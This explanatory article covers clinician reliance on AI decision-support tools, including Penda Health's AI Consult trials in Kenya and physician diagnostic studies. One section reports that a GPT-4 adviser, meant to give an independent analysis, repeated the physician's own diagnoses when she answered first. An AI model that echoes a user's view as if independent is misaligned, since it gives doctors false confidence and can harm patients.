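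The later version reviews the notes at several points in each visit and shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician can open, or a red warning that she must acknowledge. She can then change her decision or carry on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the others, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

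The main measure of reliance was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the visit still had a red warning at its last check. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who saw the warnings and for those who did not, so the warnings were making little difference to what clinicians did.

Penda reviewed the warnings, found them generally good, and began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits, and managers discussed cases where a warning had improved care. Clinicians also received their individual left-in-red rates and rankings against colleagues, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

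Greater trust probably explains only part of this change. In the first month, the system often ran slowly and red warnings did not always appear reliably, so clinicians may have missed some that they would have followed. Penda fixed these problems at about the same time. Some clinicians had also been typing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late for a warning to help, until coaches persuaded them to type during the visit. A clinician may also follow warnings because her manager is counting how often she does, whether or not she trusts them.

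A low left-in-red rate is not always good either. By the end, the most compliant tenth of clinicians left almost no visits in red, but some warnings were wrong. One clinician complained about a red warning for prescribing an injection, even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything and could not keep medicine down. In a case like that, the clinician should leave the visit in red.

Better evidence comes from 108 independent physicians, who rated a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Once coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. By the study's figures, treatment errors occurred in about 50% of visits instead of 57%. In the month before coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance.

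The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, so the absolute error rates are uncertain. When a language model rated the notes instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that suit a language model. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In their ratings, the physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment check ended in red, 54% where it ended in yellow and 34% where it ended in green. Red was a good reason to reconsider the treatment, but a clinician who took green as proof that her treatment was right would have been wrong about a third of the time.

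### A randomized trial with patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial at Penda, which began days after that study ended and measured whether patients did better. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death, emergency care and unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back.

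Treatment failed for 102 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's report of "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" is easy to misread because the number of failures was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

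The trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, such as halving the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The trial's clearest evidence about reliance comes from a review of 1,000 red warnings by six Kenyan family physicians. They judged 92% of the warnings safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4% of cases.

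So the main problem was under-reliance, even though the tool was in daily use and clinicians had been enthusiastic about it in earlier surveys. The reviewers judged 716 decisions unjustified, but clinicians had completely ignored only 232 warnings, so the reviewers must have found many partial responses inadequate too. Some clinicians may have had good reasons they did not write down, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, unlike the coaching period.

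The reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with AI. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so better notes do not prove that patients received better care. The model cost four cents per patient, and after adjustment, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with AI. The share of patients who received antibiotics correctly did not clearly change.

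### Second opinions that echo the first

American physicians have also gained less from language models than the models' own scores suggest. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model typically scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

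A different way of presenting the advice seems to have helped. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 physicians on the same cases. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's and comment on both. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, compared with 75% for physicians without AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, about the same as in the earlier study, so the researchers credit the new format rather than a better model. The participants may also have been more used to such tools by then, since more than a third used generative AI every week.

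Asking the physician to answer first makes her think before she sees the AI's advice, but in this system her answer could also influence that advice. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Her diagnoses seem to have influenced the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent.

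A language model can repeat a diagnosis that a physician has given it, and a physician who doesn't know this will count her own opinion twice. Almost all the participants said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses, but some of that confidence was unjustified when the AI had repeated their own ideas. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion can give the model the facts of the case first and add her diagnosis only afterward.

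For physicians who answered before consulting the AI, its advice helped overall but did some harm. After the consultation, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Doctors do not always adopt a model's conclusions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the doctors had received a chatbot's assessment, and did hardly better than chance. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, though they may simply have paid little attention to them.

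### When the adviser is better than its user

The case for relying more on a model is strongest when it is far more accurate than the doctor. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians in the comparison solved about 20%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that they could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Most doctors would use at least one of these when facing such a case.

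The gap would probably be smaller if the physicians had their usual aids. The test also used 304 interactive cases drawn from the journal, and a real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or look much sicker than the notes suggest. Still, a doctor can lose a lot by overruling a system that is better than she is.

As an adviser improves, the more harmful mistake shifts from accepting its wrong suggestions to rejecting its right ones. Suppose a doctor always accepts half of the wrong suggestions and rejects a fifth of the right ones. As the adviser becomes right more often, the doctor will accept fewer wrong suggestions and reject more right ones.

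| Right suggestions out of 100 | Wrong suggestions she accepts | Right suggestions she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 70 | 15 | 14 |
| 90 | 5 | 18 |
| 98 | 1 | about 20 |

The Pakistani trial resembles the top row, because half of the cases in one group contained errors, and it found harmful over-reliance. At Penda, the red warnings were closer to the third row, and the bigger problem was that clinicians did not follow good advice.

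The table shows the number of mistakes but not the harm they do. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, accepting wrong advice still does more total harm if each such mistake is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. That could easily be true of a suggestion to stop a vital drug. With an adviser that is right 98% of the time, the ratio would have to be almost 20.

Physicians would ideally accept a system's correct suggestions and reject only the wrong ones, but this gets harder as the system becomes more accurate relative to the physician. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases and a physician in 60%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, only the system would be right in 32 and only the physician in 12, so when exactly one of them is right, it is the physician a little over a quarter of the time. If she is right in just 40% of cases, the numbers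 are 48 and 8, and her share falls to one in seven. Her share is lower still if she and the system tend to be wrong on the same cases.

A physician's feeling that a language model is wrong is weak evidence unless she can say what it has missed. She also gets little practice at spotting its mistakes. If the model is right 98% of the time and she consults it ten times a week, she will see one wrong suggestion every five weeks on average, and she may never learn that it was wrong.

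A physician is better off when she can check a suggestion without first deciding whether to trust it. Njeri did not need to know how often AI Consult was right about babies' hearts, because listening with a stethoscope took a moment and could do no harm. She told Michigan Public that its advice is helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, which is easily good enough when the advice is only to do a quick examination. A doctor can't check a suggestion to withhold treatment this way, and if she waits to see whether it was right, she may find out too late.
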